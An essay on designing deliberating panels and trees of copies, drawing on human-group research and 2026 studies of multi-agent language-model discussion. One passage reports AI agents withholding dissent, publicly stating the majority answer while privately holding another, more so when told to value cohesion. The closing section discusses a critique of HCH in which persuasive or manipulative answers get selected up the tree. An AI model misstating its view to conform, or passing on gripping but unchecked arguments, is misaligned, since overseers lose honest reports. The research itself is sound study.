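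People also mistake repetition for support. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each say everything they know, the panel hears six mentions of A's merits and nine of A's faults, but nine of B's merits and six of B's faults. So someone who counts mentions will still prefer B after hearing every fact.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this by playing people a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One strong applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and a weaker one had three of each. Without repetition, listeners rated the strong applicant 60 out of 100 and the weaker one 46. When the recording repeated some of the weaker applicant's good points and the strong applicant's bad ones, the ratings were 55 and 56. Telling listeners to ignore the repetition did not help, as they rated the strong applicant 55 and the weaker one 60.

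In that experiment each repetition came from a different speaker, so listeners might have taken the repetitions as independent confirmation. But when the same speaker repeated the points in a second experiment, the bias was about as large. It shrank only when the researchers told listeners that the flatmates repeating themselves had something to gain. Even then, listeners recalled repeated points about twice as often as the others. Since a warning does so little, a designer should give panelists a written record that lists each fact once, however many people mentioned it.

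### The same failure in AI models

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested groups of AI models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four village leaders have to choose an evacuation site. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

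Across 15 language models, groups of copies that each had only some of the facts reached 30.1 percent accuracy after discussion, while single copies with all the facts reached 80.7 percent. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to discuss them by text chat.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
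| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

So people were better than GPT-4.1 at pooling their facts but worse at using a complete set of facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result on the full benchmark, 67.1 percent. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups, and versions of GPT-5 were not much better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

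More discussion did not reliably help either. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds, and its accuracy fell to 13.3 percent with 20. Discussion also seemed to help larger groups less, raising accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining more than groups of five, and the researchers had only five tasks for each of the larger sizes. Still, adding people to a panel for their knowledge also makes it easier for any one person's knowledge to go unheard.

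On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues changed only how the agents communicated and showed that the models could use the facts once they had them.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A secretary summarizes the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Everyone's facts go into their first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

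In the third arrangement, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two facts that bear on the decision and giving one reason the leading answer may be wrong. Before voting, the agent summarizes the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. Nobody tells the agents that they hold different facts. In the last arrangement, the software adds the facts automatically. Simply asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything produced 46.7 percent accuracy on the three tasks that people also did.

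Later models still have the problem. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents taking turns to speak solved 43 percent of HiddenBench, compared with 95 percent when each agent had all the facts. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 25 percent, compared with 90 percent when each agent had all the facts. The gap could be smaller in the strongest closed models, which these tests mostly leave out.

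### When people hide their disagreement

A fact may also stay private because the person who knows it withholds dissent, which means publicly stating the majority's answer while privately holding another. *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how much withholding it takes to stop a group from correcting a wrong majority. The model has two possible answers, one of them right, and three main quantities.

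- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent who privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer.
- *a*, the internalization rate, is the chance that an agent who withholds then adopts the majority's answer privately as well.
- γ, the net correction rate, is how strongly open disagreement moves agents toward the right answer. An agent who speaks honestly and sees only disagreement reconsiders with probability ρ, and anyone who reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*. The net rate is γ = ρ*r* − ρ(1 − *r*) = ρ(2*r* − 1).

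Suppose almost everyone has the wrong answer and a few agents privately have the right one. The group can recover only if each of these few leaves behind, on average, more than one agent with the right answer.

With probability *c*, such an agent withholds, and it keeps the right answer with probability 1 − *a*. This contributes *c*(1 − *a*). With probability 1 − *c*, it speaks up. It then sees only disagreement and keeps the right answer with probability 1 − ρ(1 − *r*). Its statement also makes some of the others reconsider, which wins over ρ*r* agents on average. Speaking up therefore contributes (1 − *c*)(1 − ρ(1 − *r*) + ρ*r*), or (1 − *c*)(1 + γ). The total is

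Λ = *c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)(1 + γ) = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows if Λ is greater than 1, which requires (1 − *c*)γ > *ca*. Rearranging gives γ > *c*(γ + *a*), so the withholding rate has to stay below

*c\** = γ / (γ + *a*).

(Statements take a round to reach the other agents. This changes how fast the minority grows or shrinks but not the threshold.)

For example, let ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.8, so that γ = 0.6, and let *a* = 0.5. The threshold is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If dissenters withhold 40 percent of the time, Λ is 1 − 0.20 + 0.36 = 1.16 and the right answer spreads. If they withhold 70 percent of the time, Λ is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83 and it dies out.

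Silence does less damage when people keep their private opinions. If *a* is 0, the threshold is 1, and the group can recover as long as dissenters sometimes speak. If *a* is 1, the threshold in the example falls to 0.375. When *r* is 0.5 or less, reconsidering is no better than guessing, so speaking up cannot help the group recover. On a question of values, *r* could only be the chance that reconsidering brings someone closer to the view they would hold after full consideration, and nobody can measure that.

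Mansuri and colleagues then estimated these rates in groups of AI agents from nine models. In each round, the agents gave a public answer and a private one that the other agents would never see. In one condition, the researchers told agents to "state your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else." In another, they told agents that the team valued agreement, that contradicting the group would have bad consequences and that their evaluation depended partly on cohesion. Agents withheld less when told to be honest and more when told to be cohesive. As the model predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their own threshold, and most groups told to be cohesive were far above theirs.

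Models that reason before answering withheld less information than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer so readily that they stayed above the threshold under every instruction. They also tended to share the facts that supported their own answer. Groups gained more from discussion when reasoning was switched off or at its lowest setting, and this held for all six models that the researchers ran both ways.

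Another experiment shows that withholding private answers causes some of the harm. When the researchers replaced every agent's public answer with the visible majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they published the private answers instead, only GPT-4o mini gained more than usual, because it was the only one of the four models tested whose public and private answers had differed much.

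The estimates of *c* need some care because they count every agent who moves from a different private answer to the majority's public one, including agents whom new evidence persuaded. The model also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start, because it contains only opinions. In the experiments, groups recovered when private facts reached the shared record. A panel whose members share their honest votes but not their reasons therefore misses the better way to reach the right answer.

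### How a tree loses facts

A parent cannot ask for a fact it does not know exists. Suppose the man who once lived on trial payments knows that volunteers hide health problems to get through the hospital's screening. Ana has asked him whether payment is acceptable and asked someone else how much screening lowers the risk, so he has no prompt to mention what he knows. In a tree he only answers the question he receives, so he cannot interrupt as he might in a conversation.

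Even if he mentions the fact, it reaches the top only if every summary on the way up includes it. In a tree with ten levels, a fact from the bottom passes through nine written answers. If each writer keeps it 90 percent of the time, it reaches the top 39 percent of the time. Writers should leave out most facts, or the person at the top would have a billion of them to read, but it is hard to choose which to keep.

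Imel and colleagues studied this choice in October 2026. Each task had four agents, three options and twelve facts. Five facts supported the best option, three favored a competitor and four were irrelevant. A model that had not taken part in the discussion made the decision from shortened notes. The researchers varied which facts were private without changing the facts.

One natural rule is to keep the facts that the fewest agents mentioned. With notes cut to 60 percent of their full length, two smaller models using this rule chose correctly 90 to 97 percent of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but only 18 to 40 percent of the time when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private. Averaged over all the arrangements, the rule was no better than keeping facts at random.

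Keeping the facts relevant to the decision worked better on average, with about 74 percent accuracy. But in a classic hidden profile it did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts are relevant too. In one task, a scanner supplier had passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentioned only the inspections would be true and relevant, but it would mislead the group. Accuracy depended mostly on how strongly the remaining facts favored the right option, whichever rule had selected them.

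These results also show a weakness in HiddenBench, where the private facts are always the useful ones. One model reached the right answer 91 percent of the time from notes containing only private facts, and 6 percent of the time from notes containing only shared facts. A panel that trusted whatever only one person knew would score well on this test, but it would do badly in a city where the information only one person has is a misleading anecdote.

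Most of the loss happened before anyone wrote a summary. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents talked freely for two rounds, they stated only 1.7 percent of their private facts in full, though this count misses paraphrases. A model that read the complete transcript chose correctly 26 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when it had no notes.

### Disclosure, labels and better questions

The most direct remedy is to require each panelist to write down the relevant facts they know before anyone gives an opinion. Someone then merges the duplicates. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog post that draws on a 2004 review, reports that people mention more of what only they know if told to try to recall relevant facts before the meeting.

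Disclosure will not work as well for people as the HiddenBench figures suggest. Each agent in that benchmark had a short list of facts, whereas a nurse cannot write down everything she learned in twenty years on a ward, and she does not know which parts of it matter. Copies do make it easier to be thorough, because one copy of the nurse could spend a whole day making the list while another takes part in the discussion. Sharing more may also fail to change the decision, as happened in an experiment that Imel and colleagues cite, in which human groups had an AI facilitator. This is another reason to let a fresh copy read the list and decide.

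It helps a panel to know that one member is a nurse and another has lived on trial payments, because the others then know whom to ask. But labeling each fact with the names of everyone who stated it can make the decision worse. When Imel and colleagues removed such labels from the complete list of facts, accuracy in the classic hidden profile rose by 13 to 24 points, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash going from 73 to 97 percent. The models had given extra weight to facts with four names attached, even though the researchers had given those facts to all four agents. When the shared facts were the useful ones, removing the labels lowered one model's accuracy by 11 points.

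A reasonable compromise is to record how each person learned a fact and let the parent ask them follow-up questions, but omit from the summary how many people mentioned it. Four panelists who read the same newspaper article would then count as one source, while four nurses who saw the same side effect on different wards would count as four.

The parent could also end every subquestion with "What do you know about the wider decision that I haven't asked about and the others may not know?" This would give the former trial volunteer a chance to mention the screening. The parent would first need to tell him what the wider decision is, which would take a few sentences and might steer his answer.

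Babu and colleagues automated this kind of questioning. Their controller detects confidence without new evidence, repetition and disagreement. It can then challenge the leading answer, ask the agent who disagrees most to explain, ask for a relevant unmentioned fact, or call on whoever has spoken least. With fixed rules for choosing among these moves, groups from 12 models averaged 83 percent on HiddenBench, compared with 26 percent when agents simply took turns. Calling on quiet members mattered most. The controller also tries the possible moves and compares the results before choosing one. A tree of copies could do the same by running a panel several times from the same point, which a human committee cannot do.

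Strangers may need more of this help than people who know each other. In *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale), groups tried to identify a suspect. Groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member had clues the others lacked, while groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. The groups with acquaintances pooled their information, whereas strangers merely combined their opinions. Panels in a mixed tree will mostly consist of strangers, so a designer might let members get acquainted before the discussion.

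A designer can also appoint someone to disagree. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but with more personal conflict, which could make the decisions harder to carry out. Conflict matters less in a tree, where the panelists only have to return an answer. The benefit is less certain with AI agents. On three HiddenBench tasks, making one agent in four argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 49 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. The Gemini agents already pooled their facts well without an opponent, so it makes sense to check how a panel does on its own before adding a devil's advocate.

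## Keeping confidence, talk and rank from standing in for merit

After a panel has gathered its facts, its members still have to decide how far to trust each other's interpretation of them. Nobody can check everything, so members may defer to whoever sounds most confident, talks most or ranks highest. These traits do carry some information about who is right, but less than listeners tend to assume. A good argument usually beats a confident manner when someone can prove the answer, but there is much less to stop the confident person from winning when nobody can, as with most questions of value.

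### Who gets listened to

Anderson and Kilduff (2009) studied why people with dominant personalities gain influence in groups. In their second study, they filmed teams competing to solve math problems. People rated their dominant teammates as more competent, although they were no more competent than the others. In Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson reports that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63 percent of the time and the least dominant quarter 36 percent. Speaking up gave people influence because on 94 percent of the problems, the team's final answer was the first one anybody offered.

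People can also gain influence by being useful. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2013), students did a group task and then rated each other on dominance and on prestige, which is roughly the respect people earn through skill or knowledge. Both ratings predicted influence over the group's decision. According to *Dominance and Prestige*, prestigious students gained influence through the substance of their contributions, while dominant students apparently gained it by talking more and being more assertive.

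The babble hypothesis holds that people see someone as a leader because of how much that person talks, whatever the quality of what they say. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020) found that speaking time still predicted who emerged as leader after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. An experiment described in LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) put 198 students into 38 teams that met on Zoom to plan a simulated climb of Mount Everest. The researchers assigned roles at random and gave each member unique information, so that everyone had a similar reason to speak. Teammates still tended to see those who spoke more as the leaders.

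Talking a lot can also be a sign that someone has worked out the answer. Rennie, Prieur and Platt (2023), in *Communication style drives emergent leadership attribution in virtual teams*, had 16 members of a student medical club solve hidden-profile problems by video call, in groups of four that changed every round. Each student then picked the person they considered the leader. A student's share of the talking predicted these choices better than their rank in the club did. In the fitted model, someone who did 40 percent of the talking had about three times the odds of being picked as someone who did 25 percent. But the people picked also spent more of the discussion on the correct option, and talking was less evenly shared in the groups that chose correctly.

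A sample of sixteen students is too small to settle much, and all these studies of talk measure who seems to lead, not who changes the verdict. Still, the result is a reason not to make equal speaking time a goal in itself.

### Sex, occupation and the voting rule

Jurors have equal votes, which makes a jury a good place to look for status effects. In *Representation through Participation*, Cornwell and Hans recall that research more than fifty years earlier found that upper-class men took a larger part in jury discussions than women and lower-class men. Much of that research used the mock juries that Fred Strodtbeck ran in the 1950s. *Jury Research in America* reports that status differences between men and women reappeared in Strodtbeck's civil cases, but that studies using a criminal case gave conflicting results. In Cornwell and Hans's own data, from 2,189 jurors on 302 real criminal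 juries, social status still affected who took part, but the findings on race and sex did not match the older ones.

Such conflicts may arise partly because the effect of sex depends on who else is in the group and how the group votes. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put 470 people into 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or had to be unanimous. Each group discussed how to share out money its members would later earn, and chose the principle it considered most just. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure exactly how long they spoke; an equal share of the group's talking time would be 20 percent.

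| Women in the group | Average man, majority rule | Average woman, majority rule | Average man, unanimity | Average woman, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke far less than her share of the discussion, and a lone man spoke slightly less than his. Under unanimity, the woman came close to her share, while the man took 29 percent of the discussion, well above his. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that unanimity makes a group listen to its minority, since anyone can block the decision. Both women and men in the minority used this to speak more.

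After the discussion, members privately named the most influential person in their group. Members whose share of the talking was ten percentage points higher received about 80 percent more votes. When women were in the minority, a woman got the most votes in 25 percent of groups under unanimity and 13 percent under majority rule. If every member had been equally likely to get the most votes, a woman would have done so in a little under 30 percent of groups under either rule. When women were in the majority, a woman got the most votes in 73 percent of groups under majority rule, about what chance would give, but only 53 percent under unanimity.

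Men and women who spoke for the same amount of time got similar numbers of votes. The Everest experiment also found no significant difference between men and women after accounting for speaking time. So most of women's disadvantage seems to arise before anyone judges what they have said. Interruptions may be part of the reason. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when a group had few women and decided by majority rule, hostile interruptions of women outweighed supportive ones. The women then saw themselves as less influential, and so did others.

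These results are limited because each combination of rule and sex ratio had only six to ten groups, all the participants were white, and the votes measured a reputation for influence, not whose principle won. The groups with three women under majority rule also did not fit the theory, since the women still spoke much less than the men. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when they are a large majority. Unanimity would probably give the same protection to the man who once lived on trial payments if he sat with four doctors, but it would also protect a lone surgeon among four laypeople, who may not need the help.

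### When confidence is worth following

Someone who uses the confidence heuristic treats the surest speaker as the one most likely to be right. This makes sense if people are surer when they are right than when they are wrong, and if two people who claim the same confidence are right equally often. Under those conditions, a group can do better this way than by a simple majority vote.

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, explain the best way to use such confidence. Each person votes for one of two options and states the probability *c* that their vote is right. The vote then gets the weight

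*w* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The side with the larger total wins. If it wins by a margin *M*, the chance that it is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−*M*)). The weights are logarithms because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum.

In their example, one student is 76 percent sure that a suspect is innocent and two are 51 percent sure that he is guilty. The vote for innocence has a weight of 1.15 and each vote for guilt has a weight of 0.04, so innocence wins by 1.07 and has about a 75 percent chance of being right. A simple majority would have convicted. But two moderately sure people can still outvote a surer one. If one person is 80 percent sure of innocence and two are 70 percent sure of guilt, the weights are 1.39 for innocence and 0.85 for each vote for guilt, so the group should convict, though with only 58 percent confidence.

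Meyen and colleagues compared the formula with seven groups of three students. Each student watched a different rapid sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or one that came up red 60 percent of the time. The three then discussed their answers. The groups were about as accurate as the formula and more accurate than a simple majority vote, but they weighted votes somewhat more equally than they should have and were less confident in the result.

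The task suited the formula unusually well. Earlier work had shown that people are good at judging their own accuracy at this task, and each student had separate evidence, so adding up the weights did not count any evidence twice.

The formula can fail badly when people misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose four nurses are each 65 percent sure that a treatment does not work, and they are right 65 percent of the time when they are that sure. A surgeon is 95 percent sure that it works but is right only 60 percent of the time when she is that sure. Her weight is 2.94 and the nurses' weights add up to 2.48, so the panel chooses her answer, even though it has only an 11 percent chance of being right. At her true accuracy, her weight would be 0.41, and the panel would choose the nurses' answer.

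Some questions mislead even people who usually judge their accuracy well. Asher Koriat found in 2012 that the more confident of two people was more often right on questions that most people answer correctly, but more often wrong on questions that most people get wrong. A panel that follows confidence therefore does worst on the second kind of question, where it most needs an outvoted member to speak up.

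One advantage of a deliberation tree over a committee is that its designer can test a copy of each panelist on hundreds of old questions with known answers and measure how often the copy is right at each level of confidence. If the surgeon's copy is right only 60 percent of the time when it says 95 percent, the formula can use 60 when she says 95. This works only for questions similar to the test questions, but it takes none of the surgeon's time and doesn't require her to become less confident.

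### Partners of unequal ability

People can also give too much weight to someone who knows less than they do. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, had pairs of men watch two brief displays and judge which contained a higher-contrast patch. Each man answered alone. If they disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer, and the computer then showed whether each man and the pair had been right. The researchers secretly added visual noise to the screen of whichever partner had done worse in a practice session.

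The 15 pairs who talked did worse together than their better member did alone, even though they saw, trial after trial, which of them was usually right.

The mathematics shows how this can happen. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two partners' sensitivities, where a higher value means a less noisy perception. An ideal pair would give each perception the weight its reliability deserves and reach a joint sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below the better partner's. But suppose each man can convey only his confidence, meaning the strength of his impression divided by its noise. Both confidences then have the same amount of noise, and a pair that simply adds them reaches

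(*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2.

If the partners are equally sensitive, the two formulas agree and the pair is 41 percent more sensitive than either man alone. If the second man is only a fifth as sensitive as the first, the ideal pair reaches 1.02 times the better man's sensitivity, but the real pair reaches only 0.85 times. The better man does better alone whenever his partner's sensitivity is below √2 − 1, or about 41 percent, of his own.

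Bahrami and colleagues suspect that people who talk to each other assume their opinions are equally reliable. People may feel obliged to treat a partner as an equal, or the weaker partner may want to make a difference. Fifteen other pairs, who could not talk and instead marked their confidence on a five-step scale, did about as well as their better member. In a second experiment, where both partners had equally clear screens, talking helped, and pairs who talked and used the scale did worse than pairs who only talked. A written scale therefore looks useful for unequal partners and possibly harmful for equal ones.

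This is the opposite of the error that Anderson and Kilduff found, and the same panel can make both errors. The panel may give the surgeon too much weight on whether payment exploits the poor and then, out of politeness, give four people who have never seen the treatment as much say about it as the nurse who administers it.

### What unequal weight costs

Suppose five panelists estimate the rate of lasting harm in the vaccine trial. Their errors are independent, and each has the same error variance, which is the average squared error of someone with no consistent bias. The panel's answer is an average in which the panelists have weights *w*₁ to *w*₅ that add up to 1. The error variance of that answer is one person's variance multiplied by the sum of the squared weights. A plain average of *n* such people would have one person's variance divided by *n*, so the panel is worth

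*n* = 1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + *w*₄² + *w*₅²)

equally weighted judges. With weights of 0.2 each, the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 and the five count as five. If one person dominates and the weights are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 and they count as 1/0.40 = 2.5. All five people may have spoken, yet half the value of asking them has gone.

The same weights would be right if the dominant judge were a real expert whose error variance was one sixth of the others', because the best weights are inversely proportional to error variance and 0.6 is six times 0.1. Her typical error would then be about 41 percent as large as theirs. The table shows how many ordinary judges would match the panel's accuracy, depending on how accurate she is.

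| Dominant judge's error variance | She gets 0.6 | Everyone gets 0.2 | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others' | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Half the others' | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| One sixth of the others' | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

Giving her a weight of 0.6 beats equal weights only if her variance is below three eighths of the others'. A moderately better judge does not meet that standard. But equal weights waste a real expert's skill. In the bottom row, she alone is as accurate as six ordinary judges, and so is the equally weighted panel, so adding the other four with equal weights does not improve on her judgment.

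Adding more panels does not average the loss away if the same people keep dominating. Suppose a tree draws on a hundred people of equal ability, twenty of them forceful, and seats one forceful person on every panel of five. If that person always gets a weight of 0.6, the twenty hold 60 percent of the influence across the tree. Each forceful person has 3 percent and each of the others has 0.5 percent, so the hundred people count as fifty equally weighted people. More panels would not raise that number, because copies of the same twenty would dominate them too.

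### When argument beats confidence

Groups seem much less gullible on problems whose answers someone can prove. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, set out four conditions for this kind of proof. The members must share a system for deciding what is correct, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem within it. Members who are wrong must be able to recognize the right answer when they are shown it. The member who is right must have the ability, time and motivation to show them.

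When all four conditions hold, one correct member is often enough for the group to reach the right answer. On less clear-cut problems, a correct member may need a supporter, and on matters of judgment the majority usually wins. For example, if each of five panelists has a 20 percent chance of solving a problem alone, the panel solves it 67 percent of the time when one correct member is enough, 26 percent when it takes two and 6 percent when it takes a majority.

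Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested whether the correct member of a group wins only because people who are right also sound sure. They first gave individuals written arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, without any sign of how confident the author was. Many people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. People who had been very sure of their answer were as likely to switch as people who had been less sure.

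Adults, and in another experiment ten-year-olds, solved problems alone and in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the group, even when someone else was more confident. Afterward, many participants could solve similar problems alone, so they had understood the argument and were not just going along with it.

This is strong evidence that argument can overcome confidence. It is less clear how often it does so outside experiments designed to test it. Anderson and Kilduff's teams were also solving math problems, and they nearly always settled for the first answer. Laughlin's fourth condition may explain the difference, because a correct answer can't win if the person who has it doesn't bother to object. For a panel working on a provable question, making sure that somebody challenges the first answer may therefore matter more than making everyone equally confident.

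The question "Is it acceptable to pay people to take this risk?" does not meet the first of Laughlin's conditions, because the panelists share no system that settles it. Ana can fully understand the best argument against her view and still reasonably give it less weight than Ben does. The groups in Karpowitz's experiment discussed a question of this kind, how to share money most justly, and the people who talked more gained more influence.

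A designer also has little reason to use confidence-weighted voting on a question of value. If Ben is 90 percent sure that payment is acceptable, it isn't clear what would make him wrong. He might mean that he has a 90 percent chance of still thinking so after considering the question fully, but Ana would learn nothing from that about what she would conclude.

Argument can still show people that they contradict themselves or that their view rests on a factual mistake. Someone may oppose payment because they believe volunteers don't understand the risk, and a designer can send that belief to a separate node that checks it against interviews with past volunteers. One of the better reasons to use a tree for moral questions is that it can move the provable parts to nodes where a good argument is likely to win, leaving a smaller question of value on which everyone's view counts equally.

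### What survives in writing

Many deliberation trees use only text, which removes several advantages that dominant people have in a room. *Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure* lists cues that earlier studies linked to perceived dominance, including a low or loud voice, fast speech, lowered brows and an unsmiling mouth. Readers of a written answer see and hear none of these. Nobody can interrupt a written answer, and readers can't see the writer's rank unless the text reveals it. A talkative person also can't take over other people's nodes, because the designer decides who answers what.

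Differences in length and certainty remain when people contribute in writing. *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* measures dominance in language by a person's word count and the share of their turns that contain phrases such as "you must" or "I can". It also cites a finding that extraverts write more words in computer-mediated communication. Fluent writers have an advantage too. The surgeon has probably written hundreds of reports, and the former trial volunteer may never have written one, so the same good point may look weaker coming from the volunteer.

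Even in written discussion, a name may be enough for a participant's sex to affect their influence. The Jury Expert's *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors’ Influence* describes experiments in which people read scripted messages from supposed fellow jurors, one of whom disagreed angrily. Anger made that juror more persuasive under a man's name and less persuasive under a woman's, though the words were the same. Leaving names off is an obvious precaution, but vocabulary and examples will often still reveal a writer's identity.

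Stated credentials are harder to handle because they are sometimes good evidence. The record of how each person learned a fact can help if it describes experience and leaves out general titles. "I have treated forty patients with this drug" helps the reader judge one claim, whereas "as a surgeon" lends weight to the whole answer.

Editing the text also can't remove the rank that comes from position in the tree, because the person at the top still chooses what to ask and which answers to believe.

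## How framing travels down a tree and persuasive answers travel up

Each person in a deliberation tree reads only one question from the node above and a few answers from the nodes below. Whoever writes the subquestions can therefore slant the work of everyone underneath, and an answer that readers like to pass on can reach the top through people who never meet its author. These influences are easier to notice in a meeting, where everyone hears the same question and the same answers. Someone can object if the question is slanted, and everyone sees it when one member persuades the others.

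### What a subquestion leaves out

When Ana splits the question about the vaccine trial, she chooses the wording. "Is it acceptable to pay people to take a risk like this?" and "Is it acceptable to offer poor people money to be infected?" could describe the same payment. She also chooses the options. If she asks whether volunteers should get $2,000 or $5,000, she has ruled out paying them nothing. Her original list also left out whether an infected volunteer might pass the virus to a nurse. In a ten-level tree where everyone asks ten questions, each of her subquestions gets about 111 million nodes, while the one she left out gets none unless somebody further down raises it unprompted.

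People's answers can change just because a question is presented differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Some participants read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain program. Others read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so the first program meant that 400 people would certainly die. Only 22 percent of this group chose it.

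In experiments published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman tested whether framing effects survive when people hear rival descriptions and talk to each other, as they do in politics. He gave people problems of this kind in one wording. Some then answered alone, some also read the opposite wording, and some discussed the problem in small groups. The framing effect was strong among people who saw only one wording and answered alone. It was much weaker, and often absent, among people who read both wordings or talked in a group whose members had read different ones.

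Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found something similar for political arguments in 2003. Their participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. Talking with people who had read the same version left the article's effect intact, while talking in mixed groups eliminated it. The effects also tended to be short-lived, which helps voters but not a tree, where a copy answers the question and never comes back to it.

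Hearing both sides only partly corrects for framing. In 2007 Dennis Chong and Druckman tested rival frames on adults and college students, on the issues of managing urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition between frames changed their influence without eliminating it, and a frame's strength mattered more than how often people met it. A strong frame in this study is one that people find convincing, so it can still be misleading. Repetition did matter in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments on hidden profiles, but the points in those experiments were all about equally strong.

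A node that sees only its own subquestion cannot get even the partial cure. Suppose ten people with very different politics all receive the question about offering poor people money to be infected. In Druckman's terms they are a uniform group, because they all read the same wording, and they cannot talk to anyone who read a different one. If that wording lowers everyone's approval by 10 points out of 100, their average answer will be 10 points too low, and averaging ten thousand such answers would not reduce the error. The parent may well take their agreement as evidence that the answer is accurate.

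The higher a frame enters the tree, the more nodes it affects. Ana's wording at the top affects every node, while someone one level down affects about a tenth of them and someone at the bottom affects none. A slant can also grow as it travels down, without anyone saying anything false. A person who receives the question about poor people and infection will probably ask whether poor volunteers understand the risk, and whoever gets that question may look for cases where they did not.

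One remedy is to bring rival wordings into the tree on purpose. Two people can split the same question without seeing each other's subquestions, and their parent can compare the results. A tree can also put both wordings to fresh copies of the same person, which no meeting can do. If one copy of Ben accepts payment and another rejects it, the parent knows that Ben's answer depends on the wording, and can show both wordings to a third copy. The third copy may still side with whichever wording is more gripping, as Chong and Druckman's results suggest. Each copy needs its own subtree, so it makes sense to do this near the top, where a frame affects the most of the tree.

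### Answers that people like to pass on

Wentworth's argument against HCH, in the 2022 exchange with Dai, was mostly about how answers travel up the tree. Someone far down the tree might ignore the subquestion and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by an argument for it. If the argument is gripping, the reader one level up passes it on, correct or not. A huge tree will produce many such answers, and readers will sometimes have to choose between several, so the more gripping ones survive at each level. The answer that reaches the top has therefore been selected from an astronomical number of answers, mostly for how strongly readers felt they had to pass it on.

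This selection can happen without bad intentions. An answer without caveats is easier to pass on, so the answers that spread tend to come from people who, by reflex, left out the most contrary evidence. Wentworth expected that people would similarly avoid tests that might prove them wrong, and would blame a subquestion elsewhere in the tree when an answer did turn out wrong. Those who did this convincingly would keep their credibility and influence.

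The commenter who worried about brainwashing when Christiano defined HCH had an exotic kind of message in mind. In a later discussion, another commenter thought that such a message would not get far, because readers rewrite what they pass on, and a message that works only in one exact form stops working once someone paraphrases it. The messages that last would be ones that people repair without noticing, because their own inclinations lead them to correct a garbled version. These messages would resemble ordinary human nature, "just turned up to 11."

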